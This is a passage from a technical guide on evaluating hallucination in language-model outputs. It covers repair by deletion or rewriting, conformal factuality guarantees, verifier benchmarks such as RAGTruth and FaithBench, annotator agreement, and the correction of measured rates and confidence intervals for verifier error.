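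Correcting a premise can do similar damage. In one passage, a model wrote that Homer Simpson has five fingers on each hand and therefore needs only one hand to count to five. An automatic editor found a source that gave him four fingers and changed the number, but did not change the conclusion, which no longer followed.

Deletion also changes emphasis. If a summary of a drug trial reports a benefit and a side effect, and the verifier wrongly marks the side effect as unsupported, deleting it makes the drug look safer than it did in the trial, even though the repaired summary's support rate is still 100%. The evaluator therefore has to repeat the checks for completeness and implied conclusions on the repaired text.

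### Systems that verify and rewrite

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022), the editor that changed Homer Simpson's fingers, combines a prompted language model with a web search. The model writes questions that cover everything in a passage, and the search finds a short piece of evidence for each question. The model then compares the passage with one piece of evidence at a time and edits the passage only if they disagree. RARR rejects any edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the text.

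Gao and colleagues tested it on answers from PaLM, a Google model of the time. Annotators judged 35.4% of the sentences fully attributable to the evidence before editing and 43.4% afterwards. An older editor called EFEC reached 48.3%, but often by cutting the passage to a single sentence.

Because an editor could get a perfect attribution score by replacing the passage with any retrieved document, Gao and colleagues also measured

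preservation = intent × max(1 − edit distance ÷ original length, 0)

The intent score is 1 if an annotator judges that the revision completely keeps the purpose of the original, and 0 otherwise. The edit distance is the number of single-character changes. RARR preserved the intent of 90% of the passages, and EFEC preserved 16%. When the researchers edited 30 passages by hand until every sentence was attributable, the preservation score was 88%, so making a passage fully attributable does not require drastic cuts.

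RARR tends to keep claims when it finds no evidence for or against them, which is a poor default when the evaluator has a fixed reference text.

FAVA, from Mishra and colleagues, is a model trained specifically for editing. ChatGPT and GPT-4 inserted errors into about 35,000 passages, and FAVA learned to mark and undo them using retrieved documents. In January 2024, its edits raised FActScore by 4.4 points for Alpaca 7B, 9.3 for Alpaca 13B and 3.3 for ChatGPT.

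The entailment chain that Lei and colleagues published in 2023 checks sentences against a supplied text. When the detector fails a sentence, a second prompt uses the detector's reasons to remove or rewrite it. On summaries from a benchmark with planted errors, this raised the share in which the detector found no hallucination from 49% to 66%. About a third of the rewritten summaries still failed the same detector that had guided the rewriting.

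Newer work has mostly made these designs more efficient or compared them. *FRED* (2025) fine-tuned small models on FAVA's data, and the best of them, a version of Phi-4, detected errors better than OpenAI's much larger o3. *FastDC* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) keeps RARR's sequence of checks and edits but runs some checks in parallel. If an earlier edit changes the answer, the system discards and repeats any later check that used the old version. Parallel checking and other optimizations let the whole process of detection and correction handle 1.55 times as many short answers per second and 1.22 times as many long ones, without improving accuracy.

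Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) give the most useful recent comparison in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They split 916 answers that a detector had flagged into 7,926 claims and used a Qwen model as a verifier to check each claim against the source. Of these claims, 3,014 failed. They tried three repairs: deleting each failed claim, replacing it with the closest matching source text, or having a smaller Qwen model rewrite it. A replacement or rewrite had to pass the verifier and contain no name, number or date missing from the source. If a rewrite failed, the program tried source text, and if that also failed, it deleted the claim.

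Three models then judged whether each whole answer contained a hallucination. The last three rows show the drop, in percentage points, in the share of answers judged to contain one.

| | Delete | Replace with source text | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims kept | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| Fall according to Qwen | 39.2 | 31.7 | 28.4 |
| Fall according to Llama | 26.1 | 22.3 | 20.9 |
| Fall according to Gemma | 4.3 | 2.8 | 1.5 |

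Deletion removed the most hallucination but also the most text, keeping 64.3% of the characters compared with 80.1% for rewriting. One claim was that a woman was arrested on 26 March and could face 15 years in prison. The source supported only the second part. Deletion removed the whole claim, while rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison." Splitting the text into smaller claims would have let deletion keep the supported part too.

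The measure of retained content can count text that is not useful. In a restaurant description, the program replaced a claim about a classy, casual ambiance with a complaint from the source that the menu was overwhelming, and the measure counted the replacement as retained content. Mulakkayala and colleagues did not ask people which repaired answers they preferred, so their results do not show which repair is best for readers.

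The pipeline also edited 83.5% of the answers that human annotators had marked as clean. Some of these edits may have removed errors that the annotators missed. But of the claims that the verifier rejected and the researchers could match to the annotations, only 40% overlapped a marked error. A verifier with that many false alarms is better suited to flagging claims for review than to deleting them automatically.

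### Deleting to a guaranteed standard

All these systems need a threshold for deciding which facts to repair. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, show how to set one so that, with a chosen probability, nothing unsupported survives. Their method, conformal factuality, adapts a general statistical technique called conformal prediction. It works as follows:

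1. Collect n calibration outputs of the kind the system will produce. Split them into atomic facts and have people label each fact as supported or unsupported.
2. Score every fact, with higher scores for facts more likely to be supported. Mohri and Hashimoto generated five more answers to the same prompt and counted how many contained the fact. With a reference text, a verifier's probability can serve as the score.
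3. For each calibration output, find the lowest threshold that leaves only supported facts. This lies just above the score of its highest-scoring unsupported fact.
4. Choose an acceptable failure rate α. Arrange the n thresholds from lowest to highest and take number ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
5. In each new output, delete every fact that scores below this threshold.

With 100 calibration outputs and α = 0.1, the calculation gives 101 × 0.9 = 90.9, so the evaluator takes the 91st smallest threshold.

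Suppose the bridge summary is one of the 100, and the scorer gives 0.95 to the closure, 0.80 to the cracks in a quarter of the supports, 0.70 to the cost, 0.40 to the lorries and 0.20 to the finishing date. The highest-scoring unsupported fact is the cost, so the summary's own threshold is just above 0.70. If the 91st threshold is 0.85, the summary would keep only the closure, and would lose the supported fact about the cracks along with the three unsupported facts.

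The guarantee is

P(every remaining fact is supported) ≥ 1 − α

A new output also has a lowest safe threshold, but it is unknown. If the new output is like the calibration outputs, its threshold is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no higher than the 91st calibration threshold is therefore 91/101, or 90.1%. When it is no higher, the filter removes every unsupported fact.

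A new output is "like the calibration outputs" if it is exchangeable with them, which means that every ordering of the combined set is equally likely. Random draws from one stream of requests meet this condition. The condition fails if the evaluator calibrates on news summaries and then filters medical notes, or changes the model that generates the outputs after calibration.

The guarantee covers whole outputs on average, not each output or each subject. A filter could succeed on 98% of news summaries and 66% of contract summaries and still average 90%, if news made up three-quarters of the summaries. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 outputs into 25 for calibration and 25 for testing, the share of fully factual outputs had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across splits.

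The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the output is useful, since an empty output contains no unsupported facts and so counts as a success. In the original tests, filtering raised the share of GPT-4's biographies with no factual errors from about 25% to 80%, but deleted roughly half of their facts. On maths problems, filtering raised the share of error-free outputs by about 15 points and deleted only a tenth of the facts, because GPT-4 made fewer mistakes before filtering.

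### How the guarantee fails in practice

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) tested the method on models that had a reference text for each question. The tests used biographies, maths problems and search-engine questions, and in most of them the scorer also had the reference text.

The guarantee failed when the calibration outputs came from a different model. With thresholds calibrated on GPT-4's answers, the share of Qwen3-4B's filtered answers that were fully supported could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. The drop was largest on the maths problems. The guarantee seemed to hold with some entailment classifiers, but this was because they deleted many more supported facts, and they were less reliable on answers written by other models.

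The guarantee also failed when the researchers replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the supported facts in the test outputs with plausible false ones. Performance fell sharply as the share of false facts rose. Adding false facts to the calibration outputs at the same rate restored the guarantee, but the threshold became so strict that many more outputs were empty. In practice, an evaluator wouldn't know what rate to use.

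Content loss was a problem even without these changes. At high targets, every scorer that Chen and colleagues compared on biographies kept only a limited share of the supported facts. They therefore report the share of outputs that keep at least one fact, and the success rate among those outputs. They also check whether answers that contained enough information to answer the question still do after filtering. These figures should be reported with any conformal guarantee, because the usual success rate improves when the filter deletes everything.

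Another limit is that the guarantee depends on who labels the facts. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 nano to label facts and compared its labels with those of two graduate students on 200 facts. Its labels matched the two students' labels 76.5% and 77.0% of the time, and the students' labels matched each other 73.0% of the time. A 95% guarantee therefore means that a particular judge would find no unsupported facts in 95% of outputs, but another careful judge might well find some in those same outputs.

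### Keeping dependent facts together

Rubin-Toles and colleagues adapted the method so that it doesn't keep a step like "Setting these equal" after deleting its premise. GPT-4o draws a graph that links each claim to the earlier claims it relies on. When the filter deletes a claim, it also deletes every claim that depends on it. The researchers apply this rule to the calibration outputs too, so the threshold already allows for the extra deletions. Running the ordinary filter and then removing the claims left without support also gave coherent answers, but it deleted more claims than the chosen target required.

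On competition maths problems, the adapted filter left 90% of solutions correct and coherent while keeping close to 80% of the claims. GPT also made fewer errors when it used the filtered solutions as drafts. Its original error rate was 28%, which fell to 10% when it completed solutions from the coherent filter at α = 0.05, compared with 26% for solutions from the ordinary filter.

The graphs for biographies contained loops and made little sense, because a person's birthplace does not follow from their career. Most summaries probably resemble biographies more than proofs, so a full graph is unnecessary. It is enough to list the few facts that depend on another, such as "the council will therefore ban them" after a claim about lorries, and to delete or rewrite each one together with the fact it depends on.

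### Cleaning human-written examples

Developers also remove unsupported content from the human-written outputs they use to train and score models. For example, most of the BBC summary sentences that Maynez and colleagues examined contained unsupported details. A model trained on such sentences learns to add unsupported details, and it gets a higher score for doing so when outputs are scored by similarity to those sentences.

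*ToTTo*, a 2020 dataset by Parikh and colleagues, pairs Wikipedia tables with single-sentence descriptions. Asking people to write new sentences tends to produce dull, repetitive text, so the annotators revised sentences already on Wikipedia. They highlighted the table cells that supported a sentence and deleted any phrases without support. They then fixed problems caused by the deletions by replacing pronouns with names, so that the sentence made sense alone, and correcting the grammar.

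Another approach is to throw out every example that contains unsupported content, but this can leave too little to train on. Adams and colleagues faced this problem in 2022 with summaries of hospital stays, many of which included details missing from the available notes. They corrupted supported sentences, trained a model to turn the corrupted versions back into the originals, and used it to rewrite the unsupported sentences. Summarisers trained on the rewritten examples were more faithful and more informative than those trained on the original or filtered examples.

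Asking a language model to do all the cleaning in one prompt is risky. *CDR-Bench* (2026) tests models on other kinds of text cleaning, such as removing personal details and preparing web pages, where a program can compute the correct answer. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 completed 22.7% of multi-step tasks exactly when the order of the steps made no difference and 14.0% when it did, even with three differently worded prompts to try. Order also matters when removing unsupported phrases, because a rule that rejects very short examples may accept a sentence before the deletions and reject it afterwards. Running each step separately and saving the text between steps is safer.

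Cleaning the examples in a test set also changes which outputs score well, so scores from before and after are not comparable. The developer should keep both versions of the test set and rescore every system on the cleaned one.

### Measuring again after a repair

A verifier that has deleted every fact it considers unsupported will give the remaining facts a support rate of 100%, whatever its error rate.

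Suppose a set of outputs contains 900 supported facts and 100 unsupported ones. The verifier catches 80% of the unsupported facts and wrongly fails 10% of the supported ones, so the filter deletes 80 + 90 = 170 facts. Of the 830 that remain, 20 are unsupported. The true support rate has risen from 90% to 97.6%, but the rate measured with the same verifier is 100%, and it does not reflect the loss of 90 supported facts.

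A different verifier with the same error rates and independent mistakes would report a rise from 83% to about 88%. Its false alarms make both figures too low, but the evaluator can correct them using a sample of human labels. If the second verifier tends to miss the same facts as the first, it will make the repair look better than it was. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) similarly warns that in self-correction, a model that both writes and verifies can repeat its original bias.

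The published results are consistent with this concern but don't prove it. Mulakkayala and colleagues found the largest improvement when the judge was the same Qwen model that had verified the claims. Gemma's much smaller figure is weak evidence because Gemma classified at least 94% of the answers as hallucinatory under every condition, which left little room for change. The gap between Qwen and Llama is more informative because they started from similar levels, but the two judges could differ for other reasons.

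On summaries with planted errors, Lei and colleagues measured a gain of 17 points with their own detector, 19 with a separate classifier called AlignScore, and 3 with an older classifier called FactCC. FactCC was poor at detecting errors in these summaries, which may explain its small gain. The measured improvement depends on the scorer, so a before-and-after figure from only one scorer is weak evidence of how much the summaries improved.

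To measure what a repair achieved, the evaluator can follow these steps:

1. Before starting, choose a second verifier from a different model family, set its threshold on labelled facts, and keep it out of the repair.
2. Repair the outputs, then split the repaired text into facts from scratch. The old list would miss anything that the rewriting added.
3. Score the original and repaired outputs with the second verifier, and measure the completeness of both against the same key facts.
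4. Give human judges a random sample of the facts that remain and another of the facts that the repair deleted or changed, without telling them which is which. The first sample shows how much unsupported content survived, and the second shows how much supported content the repair removed.
5. Report the support rate and completeness before and after, the share of text kept, and the share of outputs left empty. If some outputs had no errors to begin with, also report how many of those the repair changed.

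When there is time to label only one sample, the deleted facts are easy to overlook, but they are important to check because scores computed only on the repaired text cannot detect mistaken deletions.

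## Testing the measure against human judgement

A verifier checking the facts in a set of summaries will flag some supported facts and pass some unsupported ones. To measure how often this happens, the evaluator has people label a sample of the same facts without seeing the verifier's verdicts. Comparing the two sets of labels gives the verifier's sensitivity, the share of unsupported facts that it flags, and its specificity, the share of supported facts that it passes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two.

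### Drawing the sample

The evaluator should draw the sample at random from the outputs whose hallucination rate they plan to report. Labelling a few facts from each of many outputs is better than labelling many facts from a few outputs, because one misreading of the reference text can make several facts in the same output wrong.

When hallucination is rare, a random sample contains few unsupported facts. If 5% of facts are unsupported, a sample of 300 has about 15 of them, and a verifier that catches roughly 70% of those could have a true sensitivity from about 45% to 87%. The evaluator can label extra flagged facts but must then weight the results. Suppose a verifier flags 100 of 1,000 facts, and people label all 100 plus a random 100 of the other 900. They find 54 unsupported facts among the flagged ones and 3 among the rest. Without weighting, sensitivity would be 54/57, or 95%. But each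 unflagged fact in the sample represents nine, so the verifier probably missed about 27 unsupported facts, and its sensitivity is nearer 54/81, or 67%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how many human labels to collect. The judge in the example passes 30% of responses, and it recognises 90% of the correct ones and 70% of the incorrect ones. About 200 human labels, split evenly between correct and incorrect responses, narrow the confidence interval for the true rate to 10 percentage points. A few hundred labels are a sensible start, but estimating a rate of 2% takes far more.

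### Annotators, guidelines and agreement

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) hired people with degrees in English, communications or similar subjects, at $25 an hour, to annotate *RAGTruth*, a test set of answers based on supplied documents. Those qualifications are enough for news and everyday questions, but medical or legal outputs need annotators who know the field.

The annotators need the written rule for "supported", along with some examples that have already been decided, such as "expected to cost" against "will cost". A pilot shows what the guidelines have missed. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) tried out their labels on 30 summaries before building *FaithBench*, a test set of model-written summaries. They found that the annotators did not know the vocabulary of European sports and that some of the source passages contradicted themselves. They removed those passages, which is reasonable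 for a public test set, but an evaluator measuring a real system should keep such material because the system will have to process it too.

Two people should label each fact independently, with a third to settle disagreements. In RAGTruth, the two annotators agreed on 91.8% of whole responses but only 78.8% of the passages they marked as hallucinated. Annotators disagree partly about where an error begins and ends. When Belikova and Rykov scored each person's marks against the majority of the others, the average F1 was 0.29 for exact matches and 0.65 with credit for overlapping characters. A list of atomic facts avoids disagreement over boundaries because everyone judges the same units.

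Raw agreement can be misleading when most facts are supported, since two careless annotators who pass nearly everything will agree nearly always. Cohen's kappa allows for this. Suppose annotators A and B label 100 facts:

| | B: supported | B: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: supported | 80 | 6 | 86 |
| A: unsupported | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

They agree on 88 facts. If each had kept the same totals but assigned the labels at random, they would have agreed on 0.86 × 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.14 = 0.759 of them. Then

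kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.759) ÷ (1 − 0.759) = 0.50

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label is very rare. Liu and colleagues had two models check TriQua's qualifiers in biographies for misuse. One model flagged 1.34% of the qualifiers and the other 1.08%. Their kappa was 0.41, although those figures imply that they agreed on nearly 99% of the qualifiers. It helps to report the table itself, or at least how many of the facts flagged by either annotator were flagged by both. In the example above, that is 8 out of 20.

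### RAGTruth and LLM-AggreFact

Public test sets are useful for choosing a verifier. RAGTruth has 17,790 responses from six 2023 models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. The models summarised news, answered everyday questions from retrieved passages, and described restaurants and bars from structured data. Annotators found hallucinations in 43.1% of the responses overall and in 68.6% of the restaurant and bar descriptions, where models often read an empty field as "no".

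The labels separate conflicts with the source from baseless additions, and evident cases from subtle ones. Additions that may be true count as hallucinations but carry an extra mark, so an evaluator with a looser rule can exclude them. Some of the judgements depend on small distinctions. One source passage says that 3D ultrasounds are best performed between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, with the best pictures between 24 and 30 weeks. A response that recommended 20 to 32 weeks "for the best pictures" got the label "evident conflict".

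*MiniCheck* (2024) introduced LLM-AggreFact, the collection behind the verifier scores given earlier, with ten datasets and about 13,000 test claims. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* later added an eleventh dataset, apparently RAGTruth. The claims come from news and dialogue summaries, search-engine answers and Wikipedia, and nobody planted errors in them. The headline score is a plain average across the datasets, which hides large differences between them. GPT-4 averaged 75.3% in 2024, but scored 87.8% on one dataset and 59.2% on another.

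### FaithBench and the effect of choosing hard cases

Bao and colleagues wanted their annotators to spend time only on cases that were hard for automatic detectors. They ran five popular detectors on summaries by ten models from the leaderboard of Vectara, the company where most of the team worked. They kept the articles for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. The 2024 version had 660 summaries of 66 articles.

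Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked suspect passages and gave each one of three labels:

- **Unwanted:** a clear hallucination that readers would not accept.
- **Benign:** a clear hallucination, but one that world knowledge, common sense or logic supports, so a reader may welcome it.
- **Questionable:** a case where the answer may depend on whom you ask.

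A summary took the worst label of any passage in it, with questionable ranking as worse than benign. Summaries with nothing marked were consistent.

To score detectors, *FaithBench* counted summaries labelled unwanted or questionable as hallucinated, and those labelled benign or consistent as acceptable. The best detector in 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 57.65%, not much better than guessing. The published version (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) expanded the set to 750 summaries and tested more detectors. RAGAS did best, with 62.31%. It splits a summary into claims, and in this test it used GPT-4o to check them. GPT-4o scored between 52% and 56% when it judged whole summaries. Most of the detectors' mistakes were unwanted hallucinations that they missed.

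Detectors can be much more accurate on ordinary summaries than these figures suggest. When five detectors disagree about a summary, at least one is wrong, so their average accuracy on such summaries cannot exceed 80%, however accurate they are on others. The selection also discards the easy cases that all five get right. A verifier that is right on 95% of easy summaries and 55% of hard ones would score 87% on a set with four easy summaries for every hard one, but only 55% if the easy ones were removed.

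FaithBench's scoring rule lowers some results further. It counts benign additions as acceptable, so it marks a verifier wrong for flagging a true addition, even though a strict rule requires the flag. The models' ranking also depends on which labels count as hallucinations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third best when only unwanted hallucinations counted and came seventh when all three kinds did.

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) ran the same verifiers on FaithBench and three other datasets in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. The table gives the verifiers' balanced accuracy in judging whole summaries.

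| Verifier | AggreFact | RAGTruth summaries | TofuEval meetings | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 82.6 | 76.3 | 65.9 |
| o3-mini | 82.1 | 79.8 | 69.2 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.3 | 81.6 | 70.1 | 66.6 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 |

All four did worst on FaithBench, even though Tamber and colleagues had dropped its benign and questionable summaries. Dropping them made the scores higher than under the original scoring, so the 68.8% is not directly comparable with the earlier 62.31%.

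FaithJudge, which gives o3-mini the other nine summaries of the same article with the annotators' labels and notes, did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 84.0%. It flagged 322 of 396 unwanted summaries and passed 176 of 203 consistent ones. It works only for articles that people have already annotated, so it suits a leaderboard with a fixed set of articles but not a stream of new documents. These verifiers date from early 2025 or before, and current models may well do better.

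### When the labels are wrong

A verifier can also lose points for a correct verdict if the human label is wrong. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) drew 1,749 claims from 14 test sets, including all eleven in LLM-AggreFact. Four language models checked each claim. When a model's verdict differed from the human label, three judge models reviewed its reasoning. If all three approved the reasoning, two of the researchers examined the claim.

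Seo and colleagues examined 344 claims. The original label was wrong in 117, the claim was ambiguous in 159, and the model was wrong in only 68. Mislabelled claims made up 6.7% of their sample and ambiguous ones 9.1%. They warn against applying the combined 16% to the full test sets, because they had balanced their sample and filtered it heavily, discarding about 42% of the original claims as unclear on their own. The true share in their sample could also be higher, since they didn't inspect claims where the models agreed with the label.

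CLEARFACTS is the result of correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous claims. The table shows macro-F1 before and after these changes for the top five of the nine ranked verifiers.

| Verifier | Before | Rank | After | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
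| R1-Llama 70B | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |

MiniCheck ranked above three much larger models before relabelling and below them afterwards. The relabelling method may explain part of this drop. Large language models were used to select the labels for review, so the corrections were more likely to favour verifiers that reason similarly. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking, but they included o1, which is closely related to one of them.

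Other test sets have the same problem. Peisakhovsky and colleagues found errors in 128 of 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled consistent. In the SciHal 2025 competition, the test set consisted of claims on which an expert and a language model had disagreed. Schopf, Vladika and colleagues (2025) describe the winning entry, which had an F1 of only 0.60, in *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection*. They found very similar claims with different labels. When a claim added something missing from the source, annotators sometimes called it a contradiction and sometimes unverifiable. Small models trained on the competition's data beat GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and Schopf and colleagues suspect that the small models had learned the annotators' habits. A measure that scores well on such a set may therefore do worse when an evaluator labels claims by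 a different rule.

### Noise or different readings

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski showed that people often disagree about entailment for reasons other than carelessness. Disagreements persisted when they collected more judgements and when they varied how much context people saw, which would be odd if the cause were inattention. This is a problem for majority voting, which assumes that each fact has one correct label and that disagreement comes from carelessness.

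FaithBench contains both kinds of disagreement. Agreement between annotators working alone was sometimes as low as zero. It rose sharply after they discussed their labels, so many of the first disagreements probably arose because one annotator had missed an error, but discussion did not remove the rest. Krippendorff's alpha, a scale similar to kappa, was 0.749 when annotators' labels were grouped as consistent or unwanted, and 0.582 when questionable summaries were a separate class. An evaluator should publish the agreement from before any discussion, since later agreement partly reflects annotators persuading one another.

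In an example from Seo and colleagues of a real difference in interpretation, a football report mentions "United" and the claim refers to the "Red Devils". The label depends on whether the reader knows Manchester United's nickname, so a rule that specifies the intended readers will settle it, while adding annotators won't.

No rule will settle every dispute between annotators. For the disputes that remain, the evaluator can keep each annotator's label and report a range. If annotators agree that 80 of 100 facts are supported and 12 are not, and remain split over 8, the hallucination rate is between 12% and 20%. A verifier's errors on the 8 disputed facts should count less than its errors on the other 92.

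### Correcting a rate for verifier error

Once the evaluator knows the verifier's sensitivity and specificity, a formula from disease screening, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, can correct the measured rate. The verifier's flags include unsupported facts that it caught and supported facts that it flagged by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

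Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a verifier has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95, and it flags 10% of facts as unsupported. The true rate of unsupported facts is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05/0.65, or 7.7%. In 1,000 facts, about 77 would be unsupported, and the verifier would flag about 54 of those along with 46 supported ones.

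If the verifier flags 5%, the corrected rate is zero, because false alarms alone would produce that many flags. If it flags 3%, the formula gives −3.1%. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024), a paper on medical testing, notes that a negative rate has no meaning. It can arise by chance, or because the verifier's specificity is higher on these outputs than on the labelled sample. Lee and colleagues report zero in such cases.

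The smaller the denominator, the more the correction magnifies errors. The denominator equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. In this example, balanced accuracy is 82.5% and the denominator is 0.65, so an error of one point in the observed rate becomes about 1.5 points in the corrected rate. At FaithBench's 58%, the denominator is 0.16 and the same error becomes more than six points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable as the denominator approaches zero.

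The correction still works if unsupported facts are more common in the new outputs than in the labelled sample, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Lee and colleagues found that a popular alternative, prediction-powered inference, can be biased in that situation, although it often gives narrower intervals.

A judge's sensitivity and specificity change with the material, as GPT-4o's scores of 82.6% on RAGTruth and 65.9% on FaithBench suggest, so an evaluator can't rely on values measured on a public test set. Both may also change with the model that wrote the outputs, because judges tend to miss true claims that aren't in the reference text, and these may be more common in stronger models' outputs. An evaluator comparing models therefore needs human labels for some outputs from each one.

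### When hallucinations are rare

False alarms can also reverse a comparison between two models that rarely hallucinate. If model A has a true hallucination rate of 1% and model B has 2%, the same verifier would flag 5.65% of A's facts and 6.3% of B's. But if B wrote in a plainer style that raised the verifier's specificity on B's output to 0.96, the verifier would flag only 5.3% of B's facts, and B would appear to hallucinate less than A.

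Scoring more outputs doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from not knowing exactly how accurate the verifier is. Measuring a specificity of 0.95 to within half a percentage point takes about 7,300 labelled facts that are truly supported. It is usually less work to have people check every flagged fact, which removes the false alarms, and then a random sample of the unflagged facts to estimate the misses.

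A very low flag rate can also come from a verifier that misses nearly everything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that monitors AI agents handling transactions. The judge caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect, and it flagged nothing on one part of the data. The paper concludes that such a zero cannot put any limit on the true rate without human labels.

### Confidence intervals

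The corrected rate is uncertain because the evaluator has checked a limited number of facts and has estimated the verifier's error rates from a limited number of labels. Let p be the observed rate among n facts, t the corrected rate, se the sensitivity measured on m₁ unsupported facts, and sp the specificity measured on m₀ supported facts. Lee and colleagues derive the approximate variance

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + t² × se(1 − se)/m₁] ÷ (se + sp − 1)²

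The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. Lee and colleagues' full method adds small adjustments for small samples. In the example with 10% flagged, suppose n is 1,000 and the labelled sample has 200 supported and 100 unsupported facts. The corrected rate is then 7.7%, with a margin of 5.3 points either way. Checking 10,000 facts instead of 1,000 would reduce the margin only to 4.5 points, whereas labelling 800 supported facts instead of 200 would reduce it to 3.7. At low rates, most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, so they suggest labelling about ten facts of each kind first and using the results to decide which kind to label more of.

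The formula assumes that the n facts are independent, but facts from the same output usually aren't. Suppose 1,000 facts come from 100 outputs with ten facts each, and the verifier flags 100 of them. If the flags are scattered at random, the observed 10% has a margin of 1.9 points. If they cover every fact in ten of the outputs, the sample in effect contains only 100 independent cases, and the margin is 5.9 points.

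A cluster bootstrap works for any case between these extremes. A program draws 100 outputs at random from the 100, allowing repeats, and keeps all the facts in each output it draws. It then recalculates the rate and repeats the process thousands of times. The range of the middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) combines resampling with the Rogan–Gladen correction. The study used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of peer-review comments, drawn from reviews of 82 papers, made the same point. In each of 10,000 rounds, the study resampled the papers, drew new values for sensitivity and specificity to reflect the size of the labelled sample, and applied the correction.

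When several outputs share a reference text, the program should resample the reference texts rather than the individual outputs, because a confusing article can cause errors in every summary of it. FaithBench's 750 summaries, for instance, form only 75 clusters, one for each article. The same applies to the labelled sample if it contains several facts from one output or article.

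## Turning verdicts into a rate and reading published rates

The bridge summary has a hallucination rate of 60% if the evaluator counts facts and 100% if the evaluator counts outputs. Published rates use both units and several others, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing its unit.

### Facts, outputs and length

An editor can use the share of unsupported facts to estimate how many corrections to expect. The share of outputs with at least one unsupported fact is more useful when people rely on an output as a whole, as a doctor does when signing a note.

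The second rate depends heavily on output length. If each fact has probability p of being supported, independently of the others, an output with n facts is fully supported with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.98, 67% of 20-fact outputs and 36% of 50-fact outputs are fully supported. The table gives the share with at least one unsupported fact.

| Facts in the output | 2% of facts unsupported | 0.5% of facts unsupported |
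|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 5% |
| 20 | 33% | 10% |
| 50 | 64% | 22% |
| 100 | 87% | 39% |

Suppose one system writes 10 facts per summary and 18% of its summaries contain an error, while another writes 50 facts per summary and 40% of its summaries contain an error. By the same formula, the first system gets about 2% of its facts wrong and the second about 1%, even though the second system's share of summaries with an error is more than twice as high.

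In practice, errors tend to cluster within outputs. If 2% of facts are unsupported and every output has 20 facts, the share of outputs with an error could be as low as 2%, if every fact in those outputs is unsupported, or as high as 40%, if no output has more than one error. An evaluator can't calculate the share of outputs with errors from the share of unsupported facts, or the reverse, so should measure both.

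Answer length can also change the conclusion of a comparison. Lenz, a claim-checking site, quotes a 2025 study in which models produced more hallucinated text in languages with a large online presence, but only because their answers in those languages were longer. Once the researchers adjusted for length, the hallucination rate seemed unrelated to a language's online presence.

Verifier errors also accumulate with output length. A verifier that wrongly marks 1% of supported facts as unsupported will flag 18% of error-free outputs that contain 20 facts. Correcting an output-level rate for verifier error therefore requires sensitivity and specificity measured on whole outputs.

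### Averages and refusals

An evaluator can get one overall rate from several outputs by pooling all their facts or by averaging the outputs' separate rates. Suppose one summary has two facts, one of them unsupported, and another has 18 facts, all supported. The pooled rate is 1/20, or 5%, while the average is (50% + 0%) ÷ 2, or 25%. Pooling gives long outputs more influence. Averaging is closer to what a typical reader experiences, since each reader usually gets one output, but a single error in a very short output can change the average a lot.

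The way an evaluator counts refusals can change a rate just as much. Suppose a model receives 100 requests, refuses 20, and hallucinates in 10 of the 80 outputs it writes. Its rate is 12.5% (10/80) if the evaluator leaves refusals out, 10% (10/100) if they count as outputs without a hallucination, and 30% (30/100) if they count as failures. Each of these treatments appears in published measures.

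### Weighting by severity or contradiction

A plain rate gives a wrong middle initial the same weight as a wrong drug dose. To distinguish them, an evaluator can assign points to each error and divide the total by the number of facts. (TriQua's partial credit for a fact with one wrong qualifier does something similar within a single statement.)

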